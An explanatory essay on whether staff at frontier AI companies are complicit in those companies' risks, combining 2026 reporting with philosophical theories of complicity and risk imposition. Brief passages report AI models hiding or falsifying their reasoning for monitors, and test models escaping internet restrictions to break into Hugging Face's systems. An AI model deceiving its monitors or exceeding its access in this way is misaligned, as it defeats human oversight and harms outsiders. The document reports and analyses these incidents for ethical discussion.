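# Whether working for an AI developer with doubtful leadership makes an employee complicit in its risks

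## The question and the people it concerns

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of their own staff think those systems could kill everyone. Many of these employees continue to build them, which raises the question of whether they are complicit. An employee is complicit in a company's wrong if they knowingly contribute to it or join in it, and so share moral responsibility for it. The question is harder under doubtful leadership, where an employee has evidence that gives them reason to question the honesty, judgement or values of the people in charge, or their openness to correction.

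The disagreement among insiders became very public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Two Anthropic researchers then backed much of what he had written but stayed at the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and Samuel Marks leads a team that works on overseeing models. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

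In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations, held by late November, with more than two dozen people familiar with the arguments inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely, and that some insiders wanted training to stop. Her sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are among staff.

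### The companies and who decides

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet. At the end of 2026, the clear cases are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five, along with the chip maker Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House safety pledge in late September, according to Hong Kong's The Standard newspaper.

The cutoff for "near" is a matter of choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A broad definition would therefore include the leading Chinese developers too. The exact cutoff matters little, because an engineer at a company two months behind the leader faces much the same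 question as an engineer at the leader.

Training a model and releasing it are separate decisions, and a company can use a model internally for months before the public sees it. Executives make most of these decisions. Anthropic sets out its procedure in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, examines the policy after a major rewrite in February 2026. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold it to its public mission, must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead rests partly on how little a model adds to existing risk. The February rewrite dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less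 careful rivals.

Anthropic (2026) spelled out in an April revision that the company can still pause if it wants to. In November it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data.) *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical software newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone judges when the work is good enough. It accepts that something did change, since the delay also appeared in the company's prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

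OpenAI also makes these decisions itself. The Standard reported that it cancelled the release of one model this autumn because it judged the model unreliable. On 28 August it had begun training another, which it described as significantly more powerful than anything it had released. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow future releases.

The principal, meaning the person or body that commits the main wrong if there is one, is therefore the company or the few people who decide for it. Hardly any employee is in that position. Most contribute labour, and the kind of labour varies a good deal.

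### Capabilities work, safety work and everything else

Capabilities work, such as Coxon's pretraining research, improves what models can do. Safety work aims to make models less dangerous, for example by testing them for hazardous abilities, researching alignment, or building safeguards against misuse. Work with that aim counts as safety work even if it fails. Lawyers, recruiters, salespeople and accountants keep the company running without working on the models.

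Employees do move between these kinds of work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), during the November delay Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was in the process of moving more than 100 other employees. An employee who dislikes what their work contributes to may therefore be able to change roles instead of leaving.

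The line between safety and capabilities work is blurry, though, so a job title is weak evidence of what an employee's work does. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, but it exempts alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches points out that the company draws this line for itself. The line is also hard to draw because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Executives at both companies have argued that their more powerful models are mostly better at doing what users intend. If that is right, some capabilities work has a safety benefit, but Nolan adds that when a more powerful model does stray, the consequences can be worse.

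### The risks at issue

Three dangers come up repeatedly, and they need different remedies. The simplest is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how easily they can do so depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them.

Loss of control means an AI system acts against what people want and they cannot stop it. Many of the researchers who fear this worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor until people can no longer follow or correct the process. The sources who spoke to Mills said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, reading a model's reasoning, one of the main ways of catching bad behaviour, is becoming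 less reliable as models improve.

AI could concentrate power even if it works as intended. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in the *Indian Express*, worry that governments, armies and universities are coming to depend on systems that a few private companies own and that citizens cannot inspect. Amodei voiced a related fear in a January 2026 essay, which Quartz summarised as a warning that power grows faster than institutions do. A perfectly obedient model would not protect against this danger, since it would obey whoever controlled it. Someone could therefore do excellent work on loss of control without reducing the danger.

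### How large insiders think the danger is

The most widely circulated figure came from Hubinger, who wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. Other figures appear in NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of insiders' posts. The figures are less comparable than they look because people were estimating different things.

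| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Next decade | Nolan |
| Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | None given | The Standard |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 10–25% | None given | NDTV |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction | 10% is reasonable | None given | Zeteo |
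| Typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts | Extinction or something similarly severe | 5%, or 10% when asked about loss of control | None given | Nolan |

All of these figures are personal judgements, with no past cases to count and no tested theory for calculating the odds. The clustering around 10 per cent does not amount to several independent confirmations, because 10 is a round number, these people read one another, and Balesni posted his figure shortly after Hubinger's had spread worldwide. Someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand also had less reason to post. The survey suffers less from this selection problem because it polled researchers whether or not they had something to announce, but it is four years old. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI may have given the most candid answer in Zeteo's collection when he said that he does not know his probability of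 literal extinction but finds the current pace terrifying anyway.

An engineer who believes AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and helps to build it, owes some explanation of why helping is right given that belief, even if the estimate is shaky or turns out to be badly wrong. The problem remains even if the estimate is cut a hundredfold. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent, in expectation, to eight million deaths.

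Some harm has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

Anthropic, too, disclosed three break-ins by its own models that month, and it later found a fourth. It first described them as failures of operations more than of alignment, because testers had mistakenly left the systems connected to the internet. It later put more weight on the models' reckless reasoning. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security problems, and that better security practice may be a more attainable place to start. OpenAI released an open letter calling for collective action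 on cyberdefence, which more than 100 organisations signed. These incidents show that a developer's tests can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction.

### People who reject the premise

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, thinks the talk of extinction is overblown. He begins his argument in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* by describing an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and carries out the answer. He says most agents are harmless, and the worrying ones are a narrow class that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safety checks and leave running for days without supervision. He does not believe even these can become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are too uneven and limited.

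That last step is the most doubtful, because it depends on how capable the models are, which keeps changing. Mills reported that by November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mathematical talent is a long way from the ability to overpower humanity, but it is now harder to argue that the models are "too limited".

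Although Newport is sceptical about extinction risk, he thinks that unsupervised agents with powerful tools will inevitably cause harm. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing them at almost no cost to their projected revenue, though he gives no figures. An employee who agrees with him can stop worrying about extinction and still bear considerable responsibility for this harm.

A more cynical view is that the warnings are advertising. Tech Trenches lists years of alarming statements made close to product launches or fundraising, but admits there is no proof that the timing was deliberate. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. A company can profit from a fear that its researchers sincerely hold.

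The most serious defence of the work is that its benefits justify continuing despite the real danger. Amodei expects enormous gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction. He says the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also argues that a careful company in the lead can move its rivals towards better practice. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

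Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the timetable in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so it would probably take an international agreement as well. This looks like the central disagreement. Amodei promises to stop if safe AI proves impossible, whereas Hubinger complains that nobody yet has a plan for building it. If safe AI is possible but still lacks a plan, the promise never takes effect while the danger grows. Even if the benefits do outweigh the risks, most of the people exposed to those risks have had no say, and NDTV mildly suggests that such a decision deserves a more democratic process.

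### Four questions to keep apart

An employee can be complicit only if the company is doing something wrong. The company may be wronging people even if disaster never comes, because exposing them to a chance of harm (risk imposition) can itself be a wrong. It may not be wronging them if the risk is small enough or if they stand to gain enough.

A company can act badly without every employee sharing the blame, so whether a particular employee is complicit is a separate question. A pretraining researcher, a tester who tries to catch dangerous behaviour and an accountant have quite different connections to the same model, and what each of them knows and intends may also matter.

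Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and insiders feared that the executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back even when it is costly. If the critics are right about the executives, that would be a reason to doubt the company's promises, but it would not show that the work is wrong. Honest leaders could also run a company that endangers everybody.

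Resignation is only one option for the employee, who might also move to safety work, object internally, take a concern to a regulator, or conclude that staying does more good than leaving. Anyone judging that choice from outside must weigh the same options with less information, because outsiders see the employee's job title and public posts but rarely learn what the employee argued for or refused to do in private.

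## When taking part in someone else's wrong makes a person complicit

Philosophers disagree about when people who carry out someone else's decision share responsibility for a wrong. Some require that the person intended to take part, others that they affected what happened, and others only that they knowingly contributed. By all three tests, a friend who keeps watch during a burglary is complicit. The tests give different results in large organisations, where hundreds of people each do a little and the project would continue if almost any one of them left.

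### Joining in

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) starts from harms that many people produce together, such as when engineers help design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, each engineer could say that the car would have gone on sale anyway, and hardly anyone would be responsible. Kutz proposes that people are responsible for what a group does, even if their own part made no difference, when they act with a "participatory intention", meaning that they intend to do their part in something the group is doing together.

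In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) describes a villain who asks local criminals for money to hire an assassin. Hundreds of them send small donations, which together far exceed the assassin's fee. Any donor can truthfully say that the murder would have happened without them, and their money may not even have been spent. Most people would still hold the donors responsible, which is hard to explain if complicity depends only on a person's effect on the outcome.

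Bazargan-Forward partly agrees with Kutz but explains the donors' liability differently. On this account, each donor accepts the villain's promise to have the victim killed by giving money, so the villain acts partly on the donors' behalf. The account is hard to apply to employment, because an employee acts for the company, and the contract would make the company answerable for the employee, not the reverse. It applies more easily where executives act for their staff, as they do to some degree when the staff own shares. Bazargan-Forward also allows that people who cooperate towards a shared goal can be answerable for one another's acts, which might cover a close-knit research team.

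Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, think Kutz requires too much for complicity. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop, and people can likewise contribute to a wrong from outside. A supplier who sells chips to a reckless developer, knowing what they are for, may be seriously to blame without sharing in the developer's project. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends Kutz's idea to anyone who knowingly participates, whether or not they have any effect.

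Another worry is that a test which ignores effects cannot identify who belongs to the guilty group. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* raises this about the greenhouse effect, where no organisation or common intention marks off the people responsible. A company's employees can be identified, but employment alone can hardly make someone complicit. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* looks instead at how far someone's professional role depends on the organisation's principles. A researcher who trains frontier models has a job that makes sense only given the company's plans, whereas a receptionist could do much the same work at a dental practice.

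### Making a difference through someone else

The legal philosopher John Gardner kept the requirement that an accomplice's conduct have an effect. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argued that principals and accomplices both change the world, but accomplices do so by changing what a principal does. Someone who pays a hitman contributes to a death, but the hitman is the killer. Gardner thought nobody could make sense of responsibility without this distinction. People answer directly for what they do themselves, and for what others do only so far as they contributed to it.

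On this view, a person is complicit only if their help actually assists the wrongdoer. Gardner discusses someone who lends tools to a burglar who could have got in without them. The lender is complicit because the burglar used the tools, even though the break-in would have happened anyway. If the burglar had never used them, lending them might still have been wrong, but it would not have been complicity. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008), Gardner defends the underlying point that something can contribute causally to a result without being necessary for it. He also rejects the arms dealer's excuse that someone else would make the sale, because dealers must still justify their own sales.

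A person can also be complicit by failing to stop a wrong. Gardner saw no general rule that excuses bystanders, although he thought people usually do more good by attending to their own conduct, which they can control better. This reason does less to excuse a safety tester who has the authority to block a release, because she is unusually well placed to intervene.

Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, had a different reason for treating complicity as a separate category. As Bazargan-Forward explains, Kadish thought that nothing strictly causes a free choice, because the person could always have chosen otherwise. An accomplice can influence the principal and so make the wrong more likely, but not inevitable. Kadish used complicity to hold people liable for wrongs they had influenced without causing.

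Bazargan-Forward compares asking a friend to kill an enemy, with a 60 per cent chance that the friend will do it, to building a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time. If the enemy dies, he sees the same basis for the instigator's liability in both cases. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* supports a similar conclusion by comparing a killer who works through another person with one who uses a gun.

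This is relevant to an employee who reasons that the executives make the decisions. If Bazargan-Forward is right, the executives' free choice makes them responsible too, but does not in itself reduce the employee's responsibility. Their choice can still matter, because the more likely they are to cancel the project, the less likely the employee's work is to end in harm.

### Grading a contribution

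Lepora and Goodin define complicity broadly and then grade how serious each case is. On their account, people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong, knowing that they are contributing and that it is wrong. People who are to blame for not knowing these things are treated as if they knew. A person can be complicit without wanting the wrong to succeed. Complicit people have to justify their contribution, and they may be able to.

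Their short restatement, *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), distinguishes complicity from two other kinds of involvement in a wrong. Co-principals commit the wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. Other people are involved in ways that have no causal effect, such as by pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past.

The distinction between contributing to a wrong and being a co-principal in it matters for senior technical staff. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary on Joseph Reagle's website, classes a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to later harm, and consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people as co-principals. If training a certain model is wrong, the person who runs the training seems more like the consultants, and calling her an accomplice may understate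 her responsibility.

For everyone below that level, blame depends on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the principal's purpose. Reagle's site prints the formula in symbols:

`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

CB stands for the blameworthiness of the complicit person, RF for the responsibility factor, BF for the badness factor, CF for the contribution factor and SP for shared purpose. RF depends on voluntariness and on the two kinds of knowledge, and if any of these is zero, both RF and CB are zero. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is therefore complicit but blameless. An engineer who helps to build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal is also complicit, but the threat of losing a job is a much weaker excuse than the threat of being shot.

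CF has the most parts, and Lepora and Goodin define one of them, centrality, mathematically. They list every way the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and calculate what share of the total comes from routes where the contribution is necessary. If a company might develop a dangerous model by three routes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a researcher's work is necessary only on the last, the centrality of her work is 0.2. A back-up assassin also has some centrality, because the first assassin's gun might jam.

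The formula is more useful as a list of factors to consider than as a way to calculate complicity. Its second term leaves out contribution, so someone who approved of a wrong but did nothing to help would get a positive score, although Lepora and Goodin say there is no complicity without a contribution. The term also leaves out badness, so sharing a murderer's purpose would add no more to the score than sharing a shoplifter's, unless the SP score already reflects the difference.

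Lepora and Goodin insist that the badness factor (BF) measures how bad the wrong is, not how wicked the wrongdoer is. In their example, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Working for a liar is therefore no more complicit, in itself, than working for an honest person who does the same thing. The lies matter if they make the company more dangerous, if the employee helps with the lying, or if they give the employee reason to doubt what the company says about safety.

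### A researcher and a receptionist

In a hypothetical case, a company is training a model it has no good way to control, and we assume for now that this is wrong. Ruth leads part of the pretraining work, and Colin greets visitors at the front desk. Both have read the public warnings, and neither wants anyone to get hurt. Ruth could find another job within weeks, while Colin has fewer offers and rent to pay.

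| Component | What it asks | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | How free was the choice? | Very free | Fairly free, less so if other jobs are scarce |
| Knowledge of contribution | Do they know that their work helps? | Yes | Only in a general way |
| Knowledge of wrongness | Do they know that the project is wrong? | Has internal test results to go on | Has only the news |
| Centrality | On how many likely routes is their work necessary? | Some | Almost none |
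| Proximity | How few steps lie between their work and the wrong? | Few | Many |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the contribution? | Hardly, once colleagues have learned the method | There is little to undo |
| Temporality | Does it come before, during or after the wrong? | Before and during | During |
| Planning role | Do they help to make the plan? | Yes, for the training run | No |
| Responsiveness | Do they adjust their work so that the plan succeeds? | Daily | No |
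| Shared purpose | Do they want what the principal wants? | Wants the model to work | Wants the wage |

As an invented example, suppose BF is 1,000 and SP is zero for both Ruth and Colin. Ruth has an RF of 0.9 and a CF of 0.02, while Colin has an RF of 0.4 and a CF of 0.0001. Ruth scores 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 18 and Colin scores 0.04, so her score is 450 times his. Most of that gap comes from the guess that she contributes 200 times as much as he does, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. If Ruth's enthusiasm for the model counts as a shared purpose worth 10, her score rises by 9 to 27. It is unclear whether it should count, since nobody at the company aims to cause harm.

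Someone might raise BF to 1,000,000 for a wrong that endangers everybody. Colin's score would then rise to 40, more than Ruth's 27 for the smaller wrong. Few people would accept that a receptionist at a very dangerous company is more to blame than a lead researcher at a moderately dangerous one, which is a reason to distrust simple multiplication when the stakes are extreme. Still, the result suggests that a small role in an enormous wrong deserves more thought than people usually give it.

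The other tests also find Ruth complicit. She intends to do her part in the training, her work contributes to what the company does, and her results influence what the executives decide. Colin's case is less clear. On Kutz's test, he is a participant if the shared project is running the company, but probably not if it is training the model, and it is hard to say which description is correct. On Gardner's test, the front desk would have to assist the training in some way, and any such assistance would be slight. Colin also has almost no influence on other people's decisions, which is what matters on Kadish's test.

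The tests also give different results for Ruth if all her experiments fail and none of her work goes into the model. Kutz would still call her complicit because she joined in. Gardner would not, unless her failures helped colleagues by ruling out bad ideas. Lepora and Goodin would look at what she could reasonably have expected when she began.

### A catastrophe that has not happened

If the wrong is killing people, Ruth's company has not committed it and perhaps never will. This is a serious obstacle to calling her complicit under Gardner's approach, since an accomplice needs a principal who actually commits the wrong. Lepora and Goodin avoid it because they want morality to guide people before they act, so they assess a contribution by what the contributor could and should have expected at the time, whether or not the wrong later occurs. The back-up assassin is therefore complicit even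 if she never has to fire.

That only partly helps, because the assassin's employer planned a killing, while an AI company's executives plan a training run and hope that nobody dies. Lepora and Goodin think of the principal's wrong as following a plan, but an accident that everyone hopes to avoid is not part of anyone's plan.

Criminal lawyers have a related problem when someone helps with a future crime, since it is odd to say that the helper already "knows" about it. *Beyond the Present-Fault Paradigm* proposes asking whether the helper, while helping, intends the principal to act later with the guilty state of mind. Ruth intends the company to finish the training run, but she does not intend a massacre, so on this approach it would be a stretch to treat her as an accomplice to one.

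It makes more sense to look at the risk the company is already imposing, deliberately and with its employees' help. If imposing that risk is wrong, Ruth can be complicit now, even if no harm ever results.

### When a risk is already a wrong

Ordinary life is full of risks to other people. In *Imposing Risks*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) used the example of lighting a gas stove, which exposes the neighbours to a tiny chance of dying in an explosion. People may still cook dinner. Playing Russian roulette with a sleeping neighbour is wrong even if the chamber is empty. The odds explain only part of the difference, because it would still be horrible to point a revolver with a million chambers at somebody for fun. The reason for taking the risk and what the other person gets out of it also matter.

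John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that risk can wrong people by taking away safe options, which they need in a decent range to run their own lives. A hidden trap on a path removes a safe route even if the walker never steps on it. A walker who would never have gone that way may not have lost anything, but this doubt is weaker when the danger is to the whole world, since people can't go elsewhere to avoid it.

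Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a presumption against exposing anyone to risk. It allows an exception if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic nearly meets this condition, because drivers endanger one another and almost everybody benefits from roads. With frontier AI, a few companies endanger billions of people who pose no comparable danger to them. Everyone might still benefit overall if Amodei's hopes for medicine come true, but Hansson also requires the arrangement to be fair.

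People who understand a danger and consent to it may have no complaint about being exposed to it. Ruth arguably accepted the risk to herself when she took the job, but she cannot accept it for her neighbours. People who use a chatbot have not agreed to the training of its successor either. Requiring everyone's consent would be absurd, because it would also rule out power stations and aeroplanes. The realistic substitute is a decision by public institutions that answer to the people exposed. Even a good company safety policy does not replace that decision.

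Compensation works for harms that leave someone alive to receive it. OpenAI could in principle pay for the damage its models did at Hugging Face. But nobody can compensate the dead, and extinction would leave no one to make a claim. A promise to pay for damage can therefore make smaller risks fairer, but it does nothing to justify the risk of extinction.

Sharing the benefits widely would bring a developer closer to Hansson's condition. But fast development should be compared with slower development, which might deliver the same cures later and more safely. A dying patient could reasonably prefer speed while a healthy teenager preferred delay, so the same gamble may be to one person's advantage and not to another's. It is therefore difficult for a company to claim that it is taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

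### If the company is doing nothing wrong

An employee who accepts Amodei's case for going ahead can reply that there is no wrong to be complicit in. Ruth's large role in the project would then be something to be proud of. This reasoning is valid, but it succeeds only if the company is justified.

A company might be justified in going ahead overall and still act wrongly in particular ways, for instance by misleading a regulator or skipping a test it had promised to run. An employee who helps with the deception is complicit in it, however strong the case for the project as a whole. Even a good justification may not remove all of the wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* quotes their view that people who choose the lesser evil should still recognise it as an evil.

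An excuse for the leaders does not justify what they do. Suppose the executives wrongly believe that the model is safe because nobody showed them an alarming test result. They may be less to blame, but exposing people to the model's risks is just as bad. If Ruth saw the result and kept quiet, she could be more to blame than the executives, much as Sam is more to blame than Jim.

Reasonable people disagree about the odds of catastrophe, but that disagreement alone may not rule out complicity. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) examines fertility clinics that sell "add-ons", extra treatments without enough evidence behind them to be standard care. It makes an exception for cases in which experts reasonably disagree about an unproven treatment, informed patients want it, and significant harm is unlikely.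 But it finds a doctor complicit when a clinic advertises add-ons to everyone and its board pushes for routine use, because the scheme relies on doctors.

Frontier AI does not qualify for the exception, because most of the people exposed are neither informed about the risk nor asking to take it, and the harm in dispute is enormous. Ruth is like the clinic doctor in that the company cannot carry out its plans without people who have her skills. The analogy is weaker on the evidence, since some add-ons have failed proper trials, while nobody can test the risk of extinction that way.

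Disagreement about the risk does affect blame. An engineer who has studied the arguments carefully and puts the danger at a negligible 0.01 per cent is not knowingly doing wrong, even if he is mistaken. But a colleague who puts it at 10 per cent cannot use his view as her excuse. If she gives their two estimates equal weight, she ends up at about 5 per cent. To reach a negligible figure, she would have to be almost certain that he was right, which would mean abandoning her own estimate.

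### What ignorance excuses

An engineer who thinks the danger is negligible is blameless only if he made a proper effort to find out whether it is. Lepora and Goodin say that people are responsible for what they could and should have known. Nobody has a duty to discover what they had no way of discovering, and of the things they could have learned, they should have learned only those that deserved the time and effort.

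Colin could not have read a restricted internal test, so its results cannot count against him. Ruth can read it, and her expertise and the size of the danger give her strong reason to. If she skips the risk report because reading it would upset her, she is still responsible for what she would have learned from it.

Stanbury and colleagues similarly distinguish wilful from non-wilful ignorance. A doctor who doesn't know that a treatment is ineffective is wilfully ignorant if a doctor in that role ought to know, but not if the manufacturer hid the bad results. Someone who knows about a bad practice and lets it continue without contributing to it is, in their terms, acquiescent. Stanbury and colleagues think both the wilfully ignorant and the acquiescent doctor have some responsibility to act, even where neither is strictly complicit.

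The philosopher Michael Zimmerman would excuse more people. According to a review on Philosophy News, he holds that all blame traces back to a wrong the person did knowingly. Ruth would be to blame for her ignorance if she once decided not to look while realising that she should. If it never occurred to her that she should, she would be blameless. The review notes that this view would make many everyday judgements of blame mistaken. Lepora and Goodin's standard seems better suited to a well-paid specialist, who has a strong incentive to remain incurious and has probably heard colleagues argue about the danger.

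Whether a person is complicit can also depend on what the other participants knew. *Being implicated* describes Adam, who knowingly pours a toxic paint solvent into a lake. Many other people, misled by a normally reliable source, pour in enough of it to kill the fish many times over. Adam deserves anger for his recklessness, but the paper argues that he does not deserve it for the dead fish, because the others did nothing blameworthy. A lone researcher who understood the danger, among colleagues whom the company had deceived, might be in a similar position. That would be hard to claim at a company where employees often discuss the danger.

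Employees can also know the facts but fail to see that the project is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that much of the debate concerns whether people must be aware that an act is wrong to be blameworthy for it. Lepora and Goodin's "could and should" standard also covers this kind of ignorance. An employee who has never asked what the company owes to the people it endangers has made little effort to find out whether the project is wrong.

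### Complicit, blameworthy, or wrong

Complicity links a person to a wrong, but it doesn't settle whether they are to blame or whether they should, all things considered, have acted differently. Blame also depends on what they knew, how freely they acted, and whether they have a good defence. Whether they should have acted differently depends on the alternatives, including what would have happened if they had refused.

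A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit but not blameworthy, and is probably doing the right thing. An employee whose company deceived her may do something she ought not to have done and still deserve no blame. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. They had in mind aid workers who had to deal with the militias controlling Rwandan refugee camps to help the refugees.

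Some writers reserve "complicit" for people who deserve blame. A review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* criticises him for assuming from the start that blameless complicity is a contradiction. The assumption excludes some of the most interesting cases, such as undercover police officers who help with crimes to stop worse ones. It also makes the word useless for an employee still deciding what to do, since she would have to settle whether she was to blame before she could ask whether she was complicit.

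Stanbury and colleagues follow Lepora and Goodin in saying that complicity is always blameworthy *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts toward blame. Whether the person is to blame overall depends on how they respond. They might challenge the practice, reduce their own part in it, or openly explain why they are staying while raising their concerns as best they can, but a token gesture is not enough.

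Ruth can therefore admit that she is complicit without conceding that she ought to resign. She still has to justify her own work, whereas Colin hardly needs a defence. Saying that the company does a lot of good would not be enough if her work mainly makes the danger worse.

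## How to judge whether a developer's leaders can be trusted

Ruth, the pretraining lead, can't check most of what her defence depends on. She sees her own team's results, but she relies on the company's leaders to tell her how other tests went, what they have promised the government and when they would stop. If she stays because she thinks the company will slow down when things get dangerous, her defence depends on whether its leaders can be trusted. She therefore owes some due diligence on her employer, for the sake of people who have no say in what she builds.

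Deferring to better-informed leaders only makes sense if they use their information well and pass it on honestly, so Ruth has to check whether they do. Some people think this asks too much of employees, because leaders see more of the situation than any one researcher does and staff can hold strong opinions on little evidence. A company that gave way to every internal protest might end up less safe, which is a fair reason not to give each employee a veto. Ruth doesn't need certainty before she takes the job, as long as she knows the risk and keeps checking. How much effort an employee owes depends on their influence. Ruth should read the risk reports and talk to people who have left, while Colin at the front desk might do no more than follow the news.

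### Four kinds of doubt

An employee who doesn't trust the leaders may doubt their honesty, judgement, values or openness to correction, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Doubt about | What she is asking | Useful evidence | Evidence that often misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Do they tell the truth when it is inconvenient? | Statements she can compare with documents, or with what they told someone else | A warm or awkward manner |
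| Judgement | Do they estimate dangers well and decide sensibly? | Past forecasts and decisions, given what they knew at the time | Results that owed a lot to luck |
| Values | What would they give up for safety? | Choices in which safety cost them money or power | Statements of concern |
| Openness to correction | Do they change course when someone shows they are wrong? | How they treat critics, and reversals that nobody forced on them | Apologies after a leak |

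A person can have one of these doubts without another. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it was more cautious. When he resigned, he still considered its efforts genuine, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), but he believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Someone could share this doubt about Anthropic's judgement in going ahead while believing everything its leaders say.

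A leader's honesty matters most in practice, because an employee needs it to assess everything else. Good advisers can make up for a leader's poor judgement, but they can't help much if the leader misinforms them.

A single episode can also count differently depending on which of a leader's qualities we are judging. In March 2026, while the White House was looking for a way to settle a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, somebody leaked a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, thought the memo needlessly inflamed the dispute, which is a criticism of Amodei's judgement. Amodei apologised and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and Albergotti took this as a sign that he learns fast. But Amodei was trying to placate an administration that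 could badly damage his company, so the apology is weak evidence of how he would respond to a junior researcher.

### Costly promises

A leader can easily express concern about AI's risks, and doing so helps recruit worried researchers. Sincere and cynical leaders would both do it, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. A sacrifice is stronger evidence because a cynical leader would be less likely to make one.

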